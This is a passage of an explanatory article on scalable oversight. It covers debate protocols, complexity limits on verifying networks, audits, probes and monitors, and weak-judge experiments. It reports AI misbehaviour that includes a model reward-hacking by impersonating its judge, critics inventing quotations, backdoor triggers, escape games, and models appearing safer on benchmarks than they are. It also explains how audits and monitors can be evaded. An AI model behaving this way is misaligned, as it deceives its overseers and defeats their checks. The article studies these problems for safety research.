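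Soundness doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects a prover's fragile argument even if it is correct, which makes debate less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are often fragile because one false step can invalidate the whole proof. The paper suggests that future protocols could require a formal proof in Lean for mathematical claims and use debate for conclusions based on a lot of uncertain evidence.

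The guarantee covers average performance over a range of questions, so the judge may still get a particular question wrong. The estimator in the theorem also depends on the prover, so training has to let the estimator adapt to the prover's strategy. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Three theorists, Chen, Li and Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

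### Objecting to fragile arguments

The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen removed several of these limitations in October 2026. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can object that an argument is too fragile. If it doesn't, it picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

Suppose the proponent claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some method, and lists 66 that it says do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the method, so the proponent has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. Even without knowing which ones, the opponent has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding one by picking from the list at random.

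If the proponent instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the method, a single false claim would change the result, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol sets a limit ρ on this sensitivity, and the proponent loses immediately if its argument exceeds the limit. Complexity theorists call this measure fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to ρ-stability.

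If the original claim is false, the opponent catches the proponent with probability at least 1/ρ^d in each run, whatever the proponent does. Repeating the debate O(ρ^d·log n) times makes an undetected lie very unlikely. For example, if each claim depends on 99 smaller ones, ρ is 4 and there are three rounds, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 per run. After 300 runs, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. Checking the whole argument would require going through 99³, or about 970,000, final claims.

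An honest proponent always wins if it can find a decomposition within the limit and answer every smaller claim. Both guarantees hold for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. This makes the protocol easier to rely on than prover-estimator debate, where soundness holds only on average, but it handles exactly the same class of arguments. The proponent in the prime-number example would lose because its argument is fragile, and so would an honest proponent whose only argument had the same structure.

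Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each final claim poses a different question. If the opponent and judge can learn human judgements only by asking questions, they must ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, even if they can see the whole argument in advance.

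The bound covers the opponent's oracle queries as well as the judge's, so doubly-efficient debate can work with only one query from the judge, but its debaters have to go through the entire argument. To beat the bound, a protocol would have to use some information about how human judgement works, and nobody can rewrite a person's judgement as a formula.

### When one prover is enough

All these debates assume that one side is honest, or at least that training rewards it for arguing honestly. Chen and colleagues object that this may not be true. If neither model defends the truth, the theorems above guarantee nothing. Debate also assumes that the two models are equally capable, and it may sometimes be easier to lie than to refute a lie.

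They return to a single prover and avoid the 2025 impossibility result by restricting the computation. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A majority vote with a clear margin is robust, but checking whether an even number of 1,000 drivers answered "yes" isn't, because changing one answer changes the result. To make a robust computation give the wrong output, the prover must falsify more than a share ε of the answers. If ε is 10%, an overseer who checks 44 answers at random will catch such a prover more than 99% of the time.

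The overseer must also check that the prover asked the right questions and used the answers correctly. One version of the protocol does this with O(1/ε) questions to the oracle and a running time close to n + 1/ε, but it relies on cryptography. The versions without cryptography take longer when the circuit is deep. Another result covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials. These can represent a database but, as far as anyone knows, not a person.

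Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, do without the cryptography when the overseer controls the computer the prover runs on. She saves the prover's state and restores it before each question, so the prover can't adapt its answers to her earlier questions. After a single preparatory pass through the circuit, her running time depends almost entirely on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the circuit. Even a prover with unlimited compute can pass off a false output with probability at most 1/3, and repeating the check lowers that probability.

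They tested this on robust circuits that consulted an oracle between 256 and 67 million times. The oracle was a small program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier needed a median of about 76 questions across the whole range, with an error probability of 2^−40. It was faster than running the circuit directly only when the circuit consulted the oracle more than about seven million times, and for the largest circuit it took an eighth of the time. No person took part, so the experiment tests how many questions and how much time the protocol needs, but not whether human judgements are robust enough for it. The guarantee also fails if the model can save notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind.

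## Properties that must hold on every input

Debates and interactive proofs check one answer at a time. Before the dispatcher lets the route planner run unattended, she may want to know that it will never send a van over the weak bridge, whatever orders come in. This can be hard to check even if each run is short and she has enough compute to repeat it, because there are so many possible inputs. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and each extra token multiplies that number by 100,000.

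### One exception is enough

A single input on which a system does X disproves the claim that it never does X, and anyone who has that input can confirm this by running the system once. The input is a certificate that the claim is false, but there is no obvious certificate when the claim is true. The class coNP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. The hardest problems in this class, called coNP-complete, can be solved in polynomial time only if P equals NP.

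A question about even a small neural network can be coNP-complete. Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds a ReLU network that scores plans. A plan consists of n yes-or-no choices and is scored against m rules. Each rule lists three conditions, such as "van A goes out, or van B goes out, or the mechanic stays", and a plan obeys the rule if it meets at least one of them. The network has n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 other neurons, and its output is the number of rules the plan obeys. Inputs such as 0.7, which don't stand for yes or no, never score higher than the plan they round to.

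The claim that the output never reaches m is therefore true exactly when no plan obeys every rule. For 100 choices and 400 rules, the network has only 1,201 neurons besides its inputs, and a computer can run it in a tiny fraction of a second. But a fast method that checked this claim correctly for every such network could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly.

Such cases do not seem to depend on finely tuned weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even after small random noise changes every weight, no verifier that is always right runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

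Checking for backdoors can be harder still. Wurm considers triggers that cause the same misbehaviour whatever input they are added to. Even an overseer who knows the trigger must check that it works on every input, so neither a "yes" nor a "no" answer has an obvious certificate. Wurm proves that when triggers come from a finite alphabet, this problem is complete for the class one level above NP and coNP. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks can't solve it unless these levels collapse into one another, which most theorists doubt.

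### A small network applied again and again

Some systems apply the same network many times. A network that steers a vehicle, for example, runs once per control step, and each output affects the next input. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) studied a very small version of this. Their ReLU network has at most four neurons in each layer, and it turns four numbers between 0 and 1 into four more, which become its next input. They asked whether any starting point in a given region leads to a bad region. The answer is "no" exactly when the system is safe from every starting point in the given region.

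| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity of the question |
|---|---|
| T, written as a row of T marks | NP-complete |
| T, written in digits | NEXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

How T is written matters because theorists measure running time against the length of the question. A limit of a million takes a million tally marks to write, but only seven digits. In the first row, a checker given a bad starting point can run all T steps in polynomial time. In the second row, T can be exponentially larger than the length of the question, so even confirming a bad starting point may take exponential time.

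A polynomial-time method might exist for the question in the first row, since P might equal NP. No such method can answer the question in the second row in every case, because NEXP contains all of EXP, and the time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems in EXP can't be solved in polynomial time.

The proof shows how to turn any Turing machine into a network of this kind:

1. One number stores a tape. Each 0 on the tape becomes the digit 1 and each 1 becomes the digit 3, after the point in base 4. The tape 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 55/64.
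2. To read the first symbol, the network tests where the number lies. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those that start with 3 lie between 3/4 and 1. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so they need this gap. Ordinary binary doesn't provide one.
3. To move along the tape, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts the first digit. Here 4 × 55/64 − 3 = 7/16, which is 0.13 in base 4, the code for the tape 01.

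One of the four numbers stores the tape to the left of the head, and another stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape. A third number is scratch space.

The fourth number is needed because some starting points don't encode any tape. For example, 0.6 begins with the digit 2 in base 4. The simulation could do anything from such a point, including enter the bad region, which would make the network look unsafe for reasons unrelated to the Turing machine. The network can't convert these points into valid codes, because any continuous function from the whole region to the valid codes is constant. Instead, it checks each digit before using it and stores the largest error so far in the fourth number. For 0.6 the error is 0.4. The bad region includes only points whose fourth number is 0, so a starting point reaches it only if the Turing machine reaches a chosen final state on some actual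 tape.

Estimating the network's worst output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is still NP-hard, NEXP-hard or undecidable in the same three cases. Checking that every input is safe is coNP-complete even for a single pass through a network this narrow. Bournez and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for verification depends on the number of steps or layers rather than on width.

However, the construction needs exact arithmetic, because each move along the tape multiplies any rounding error by 4. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits of precision, enough for about 12 base-4 digits, so it could store only about a dozen cells of tape. Four such numbers have at most 2^128 combinations of values, so a checker could decide even the third question in principle, though not in practice. Bournez and colleagues also point out that their network stretches small differences at every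 step. They believe the two harder rows don't apply to networks that never do this, but they haven't proved it. They leave attention, the central mechanism of transformers, as an open problem.

### Transformers with very long inputs

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for transformers that read a string and either accept or reject it, deciding whether a given one accepts any string at all is EXPSPACE-complete. If "accept" stands for the forbidden output, this is the problem of checking whether the transformer ever produces that output. EXPSPACE-complete means that the problem is as hard as any problem a program can solve with an exponential amount of memory. EXPSPACE contains EXP, so the time hierarchy theorem again rules out a polynomial-time method.

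The difficulty is that the shortest input a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. One example in the paper accepts only strings that list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each number and rules about which letters can be neighbours. Such a list can represent the whole tape of a Turing machine. A transformer whose size is polynomial in N can require a long series of these lists, so that it rejects every string shorter than roughly 2^(2^N) symbols but still accepts a longer one.

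In these transformers, attention copies information to each position from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. Deployed models usually take a weighted average over many positions instead. Bergsträßer and colleagues argue that their model is still relevant because their results also hold with fixed-precision numbers.

The length of the input is a bigger difference. If a deployed model can read at most a million tokens at once, any exception is at most that long, and an overseer given one can confirm it by running the model. For a single pass, the problem drops from EXPSPACE to coNP, provided the size of the question includes this maximum length. The problem may still be far too hard to solve, but the time hierarchy theorem no longer proves this.

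### What the impossibility claims establish

The most general result of this kind is Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no checker can decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the forbidden output. To find out whether program P halts on input w, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, silently runs P on w, and then prints the forbidden output. Q prints that output on every input if P halts on w, and never prints it otherwise. Checking Q would therefore tell us whether P halts on w, but no program can decide this for every P and w.

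Rice's theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether its last few lines discard every route over the bridge. An overseer can require a feature like this if it guarantees the behaviour she wants, but she will then reject some safe programs that lack it.

The theorem also requires programs with unlimited memory and time. If designers force every system to halt, as Melo and colleagues propose, a checker can in principle try every input from a finite set. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts this for any one finite system but argues that no general method can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations. He bases this on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no program can decide whether a given logical statement is true in every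 finite structure.

The dispatcher doesn't need that much. She has one planner on one computer, and the paper says the question is decidable in her case. It adds that checking one finite system can be PSPACE-hard. If P and PSPACE differ, this rules out only polynomial-time methods, although the paper claims it rules out every sub-exponential method.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code, and proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will still hold after the next change. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe. It rules out a single method that works for all such systems, but an overseer could still refuse to run each new version until she has checked it. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that AI supervisors don't help, because any supervisor capable of the job would itself need supervising. That is too strong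 as a general claim, because the verifier in an interactive proof needs no supervision once people have proved it sound, though it can check only formally stated claims.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the broader claim that five separate mathematical barriers make safe and highly capable AI impossible. The computational barrier is that checking perfect safety is coNP-complete, which agrees with the results above. Yao says this also holds when some error is acceptable, and that a tolerance of one failure in a billion is well within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system.

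The theorem covers only tolerances smaller than the lowest possible nonzero failure rate. If all inputs of n bits are equally likely, that rate is 1/2^n, so a tolerance of one in a billion qualifies only if inputs have at most 29 bits. That is at most about 537 million inputs of any one length, few enough for an overseer to try them all. For longer inputs, the theorem doesn't apply to that tolerance.

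Another of Yao's barriers is that safe systems take up zero volume in the space of all possible systems, so a random choice would never find one. Yao illustrates this with 50,000 random policies, but 186 of them (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%, and a set of zero volume should have produced none.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several of these results and argues that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended use. It also notes that the results concern worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify.

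### How much random tests can establish

An overseer who accepts a small failure rate doesn't have to check exponentially many inputs. Suppose she runs m independent tests on randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^m. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/m, so she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/m. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

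After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If people use the system a billion times a day, that still allows up to 300,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the overseer would need three billion clean tests, as many as three days of actual use, and each test requires a full run of the system.

The bound applies only when the test inputs come from the same distribution as real inputs, so it doesn't apply if an attacker chooses the real ones. Yao points out that for any fixed set of tests, some system passes them all and fails on another input. Choosing the tests at random after the system is final prevents its makers from preparing for those tests, but it doesn't make rare triggers easy to find. If a trigger appears in one use out of a trillion, 10,000 random tests have a one in 100 million chance of including it.

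The system must also behave the same way in tests as in use. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks after researchers trained them on texts about evaluation procedures. This suggests that such benchmarks can make a model look safer than it is.

### Proving properties of trained networks

Formal verification tools try to prove that a network behaves acceptably on every input in a given region. A small example shows how they work. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes a network that computes

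ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y),

which is always the larger of x and y. Suppose we want to prove that if x and y are both between 0 and 1, the output is never above 1.

A tool might first work out a range for each neuron. The first two terms are each between 0 and 1, and the third is 0, so the output is at most 2. This is true but too weak to prove that the output is at most 1, so the tool then splits the problem according to whether x − y is positive. If it is, the output is (x − y) + y = x, which is at most 1. Otherwise, the output is y, which is also at most 1.

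One split was enough here, but a network with k undecided neurons may need up to 2^k cases. The best tools therefore try to find ranges tight enough to settle most neurons without splitting. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can handle networks with more than a million neurons for some properties, but that networks larger than a few million neurons are still a challenge.

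The main property at that scale is robustness, which means that small changes to a given input never change the network's classification. For an image, this covers every point in a region around it, but not every possible image. Many other properties are hard even to state. Bollig notes that someone who could write down exactly when a picture shows a dog probably wouldn't need a neural network to recognise dogs.

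Most of these tools also assume exact arithmetic, and rounding can make their proofs invalid for the code that runs. For example, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU, always increases with x in exact arithmetic. But in 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which do take rounding into account, on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, and they couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. The largest networks had 170,000 parameters, while a small language model such as Llama-3.2-3B has about 19,000 times as many.

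### Explanations as certificates

If a network misbehaves on none of 10^500 inputs, there is probably a reason for it in the network's structure. If someone could write that reason down, a checker might use it as a certificate that the property holds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has formalised this idea as a mathematical conjecture.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which each gate's output determines its input. Take a reversible circuit C with 3n bits of input and 3n bits of output. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. As Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states it, the computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

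- for every C that has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A circuit would almost never have property P by chance. If n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. We would therefore expect 1,024 of these inputs to give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none do is about 10^−445. But a circuit that flips every bit obviously has the property, because it turns every final 0 into a 1. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some explanation that V can check.

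The 99% figure makes the conjecture much weaker than a demand for proofs. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, and every true claim of this kind would have a short proof. At 99%, V can accept some circuits that lack the property. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has property P with a probability of only about 37%. ARC expects that V would have to accept such circuits, because some of them do have the property and there may be no further explanation.

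V would therefore not be sound in the sense an overseer needs. Another limitation is that its low error rate applies to random circuits, and trained networks are not random. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose using very wide neural networks with random weights instead of reversible circuits. They show that, with suitable settings, such a network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU does not meet this condition unless about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. They argue that if the conjecture is true, rare behaviours probably leave detectable structure, and that if it is false, circuits nobody can explain may be common.

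The conjecture appears to be open, and UK AISI lists proving it as a research problem. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that the conjecture, together with one extra assumption, implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics even if it is true, because a proof would have to rule out any circuit having the property by pure chance. Researchers might still find a verifier that works in practice.

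The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to a more concrete goal of estimating a network's behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling could. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a possible safety use, in which developers would estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and then train it until the estimate is acceptably low. For very rare failures, such an estimate could replace billions of tests. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, reports that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling, and that the team has moved on to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

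## How real overseers differ from time-bounded machines

The time hierarchy theorem describes an overseer by one number, the t(n) steps she can take before giving her verdict. The dispatcher has ten minutes before the van leaves, but she also has the following day, several computers, the records of past nights and perhaps some influence over how the supplier builds the planner.

### Several budgets instead of one

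Checking in parallel reduces elapsed time but not total compute. Suppose the planner saves a copy of its memory every ten minutes, dividing its six-hour run into 36 stretches. The dispatcher can give each stretch to a separate computer, which starts from one saved copy, runs the program for ten minutes and compares the result with the next copy. If all 36 comparisons match, the whole run was faithful, because the starting point is correct and each copy follows from the one before. The check takes little more than ten minutes, even if every step of the run depended on the step before it. It still uses six hours of computing in total, so the theorem's limit on total work still applies. The dispatcher also needs the saved copies, though she doesn't have to trust them.

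The overseer can finish other checks after the van has left. A late check can't change tonight's route, but it can deter a provider that expects a penalty for cheating. *Seal, Then Sample* shows that, for a provider that cares only about its average profit, cheating doesn't pay if a·p·F is greater than g, where a is the probability of an audit, p is the probability that the audit finds the cheating, F is the penalty and g is the gain. In the paper's example, a provider of a 70-billion-parameter model falsifies one piece of its record, and an audit has only a 3/161 chance of finding it. The penalty must then be more than 53.7 times the gain if the overseer audits everything, or 537 times if she audits a tenth. A company may fear such a fine, but it is less clear what would deter an AI system.

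An overseer can also build on earlier computation. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) studies monitors that consist of a few extra weights attached to the model. These weights switch on only after a special marker in the text, so the monitor can start from what the model computed while producing the behaviour.

Reading the system's internals can take even less compute. A probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers inside a network as input. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that probes did at least as well as monitors built on language models with about a billion parameters, while using orders of magnitude less compute. Larger monitors did better than probes alone. But when a probe screened everything and sent only suspicious cases to a larger monitor, the pair typically did as well as the larger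 monitor alone, with a half to a third of the compute. These results are averages on test data, so they don't conflict with the time hierarchy theorem, which is about the worst case.

### Re-running one output in ten

Suppose the dispatcher has a tenth of the planner's compute, and every output takes the same compute to produce. She can re-run one output in ten, chosen at random. If the planner breaks a rule k times, the probability that she misses all of them is 0.9^k. The table shows her chance of catching at least one, and how it falls if she recognises only half of the violations she re-runs.

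| Violations | She recognises all of them | She recognises half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 44 | 99% | 90% |

If she recognises every violation she checks and stops the planner at the first one, an average of nine violations get past her before then. A company can tolerate nine late deliveries, but she has only a 10% chance of catching a single act that nobody can undo, such as sending a van onto a bridge that collapses.

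The first column of percentages depends on three assumptions. One is that the planner can't predict which outputs she will re-run. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking language models that run on other people's computers, draws its random sample only after those computers have committed to their results. Its checks also look the same as real requests to those computers.

The choices must also be independent. If the dispatcher audits one whole night in ten, and the planner breaks the rule ten times on the same night, her chance of catching it is 10% instead of 65%.

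Finally, she has to recognise a violation when she re-runs it. If she often misses violations, she can compensate by running more audits. *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives the example of a provider that cheats on 10% of requests and a test that detects 1% of the cheating. Each audit then exposes the provider with probability 0.1%, so about 3,000 audits will catch it with probability 95%. As with random tests, this number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles. But more audits don't help if the test can never detect the violation.

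An overseer who knows which outputs are riskiest can do better than re-running a random sample. If a tenth of the outputs are irreversible acts and she can tell which they are, she can re-run all of them before they take effect. Or if a probe flags a tenth of the outputs, including 80% of the violations, she can re-run only those and have an 80% chance of catching a single violation. But if the system can predict which outputs the probe will flag, it could misbehave in the others, so she would still want some random audits.

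Audits can also estimate how often a system goes wrong, and here human time and machine time have different prices. If people check randomly chosen outputs, they need θ(1 − θ)/τ² checks to estimate an error rate θ with a standard error of τ. For an error rate of 10% and a standard error of one percentage point, that is 900 checks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compares this with using an AI judge for most of the work, while people check enough outputs to correct for the judge's mistakes. The cheapest mixture costs as much as

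(√A + √(r·D))²/τ²

human checks. Here r is the price of an AI judgement divided by the price of a human one, and A and D measure how much uncertainty comes from the human checks and the AI judgements. To take made-up values, let A be 0.04 and D be 0.05. If an AI judgement costs a hundredth as much as a human one, the mixture costs the equivalent of 494 human checks. If it costs a quarter as much, the mixture costs the equivalent of 972, and the company would do better to have people check everything.

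### When the overseer has more compute than the system

An overseer that is smarter than an AI system and has more compute can still be unable to judge the system's answer. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent, B, that rewards a weaker agent, A, for its answers to get A to do its best at what B wants. B may be unable to judge an answer because A may have thought of something that B hasn't.

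Suppose B asks A for part of a solution to a Sudoku-like puzzle that has very many solutions. A finds a complete solution and writes down a third of its numbers. B can solve the puzzle too, probably faster than A, but most of B's solutions won't match A's numbers. To check whether A's numbers belong to any solution, B may have to search through a huge number of ways to fill in the rest. If B can't do that, B can't tell whether A solved the puzzle or just wrote down numbers that break no rule so far.

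The dispatcher would have the same difficulty if the planner printed only the first ten stops and a claim that they begin a round trip of at most 180 kilometres. Even with a faster computer, she might find several short routes that begin differently and learn nothing about the planner's route. If the planner also printed the other thirty stops, she could add up the distances herself.

This remedy works when a good answer has a short justification. According to a reply on the Arbital page, some good answers have none. For example, B may want cat pictures that contain no hidden messages. If A has hidden a message, revealing it proves that the picture is bad, but an honest A has no comparable evidence that its picture is clean. B can't tell the clean pictures from the others, so it can't reward them more.

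B could try to read A's thoughts as well as its answer. B would then have all of A's information, but would also have to understand how A's mind works. Christiano also suggested rewarding A for explanations that tell the overseer more about the action. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when a good explanation would make the overseer rate the action lower, A has to give up one part of its reward to get the other. Another problem, raised in the reply on Arbital, is that A may choose actions because there is a lot to explain about them, even if they are worse.

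### Standards that nobody has written down

The dispatcher can recognise a route over the weak bridge because the rule is precise. She has no precise rule for judging whether a driver would find the schedule reasonable. With more compute, she could apply a precise rule to more routes, but she still wouldn't know what the rule should be.

A system could therefore do harm while still meeting the standard. UK AISI's research agenda gives the example of research advice, where many answers may be acceptable. If ten plans look equally good, a system could always choose the one that makes a later attack easier, and a reviewer would have no grounds to reject it. The agenda notes that current theorems on prover-estimator debate guarantee nothing for questions that have no perfect answer. It suggests looking for a weaker guarantee that the debate produces the model's honest best guess.

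Unwritten standards also undermine the assumptions behind the audit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, much of which is hard to supervise, optimisation pressure will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The agents' errors may also be more alike than human errors, because the agents share weights, data and training methods.

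Human reviewers' errors are also correlated, according to UK AISI, because different people often have the same biases. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of mistakes. If they miss them independently, 9% of mistakes get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 30% do.

### How often a weaker model wins

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as models become more capable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop or expose a "Houdini". They scored each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%.

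Each model also received two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, based on how often it won. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to show how these ratings rise with general ability. They generally expect a rating to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, then rise steadily with ability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible.

The paper uses the lines to predict how often oversight would succeed if it were built up in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For example, two stages that each succeed 70% of the time give 49% overall. The table shows the predicted success rate for a total gap of 400 points, with the best number of stages for each game.

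| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy among six players | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | Both sides improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

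The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but it is less than two percentage points better than chance, because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flaws worked as intended, and the working flaws were no harder to spot. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the game tests storytelling as well as security.

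The predictions also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the stages don't affect one another. If a model fooled its overseer and then became the next overseer, the second assumption could fail badly. The models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be. Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, not compute, so we can't infer from these numbers how much extra compute an overseer would need.

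### Debate with weaker judges

The theorems about debate assume that the debaters play optimally and that the judge makes no mistakes on the questions she settles herself. Experiments with real models show that the outcome depends heavily on how the judge treats the arguments.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In the basic version, the stronger model gave an answer and argued for it. In the debate version, a second copy of that model also said whether it agreed and why. The table gives the change in the judge's score, which counts correct and incorrect answers equally. It also shows how often the judge had checked the answer for itself in a sample of its correct verdicts.

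| Debater and judge | Task | Change with a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
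| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and a simpler prompt cut the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's statement as if it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to support a general rule. Further rounds of argument made no difference, so a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit.

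Training is a harder test because a model can learn to exploit its judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the model was rewarded only for convincing the judge, it learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

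In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when training used the true answers, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the finding that, after the peak, accuracy held up with the critic but declined without it. This matters because developers without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

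The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words, the critic often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. All these problems had answers that a program could check, but Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may be much more vulnerable to persuasion on questions of value.

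*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges also gained from debate. Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but it didn't improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Judges chose between two answers, so even after a debate they did only slightly better than guessing.

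Adding more judges does not always make up for the lack of a better one. Having people vote separately and giving their votes different weights raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In discussions among similar AI judges, minorities with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it.

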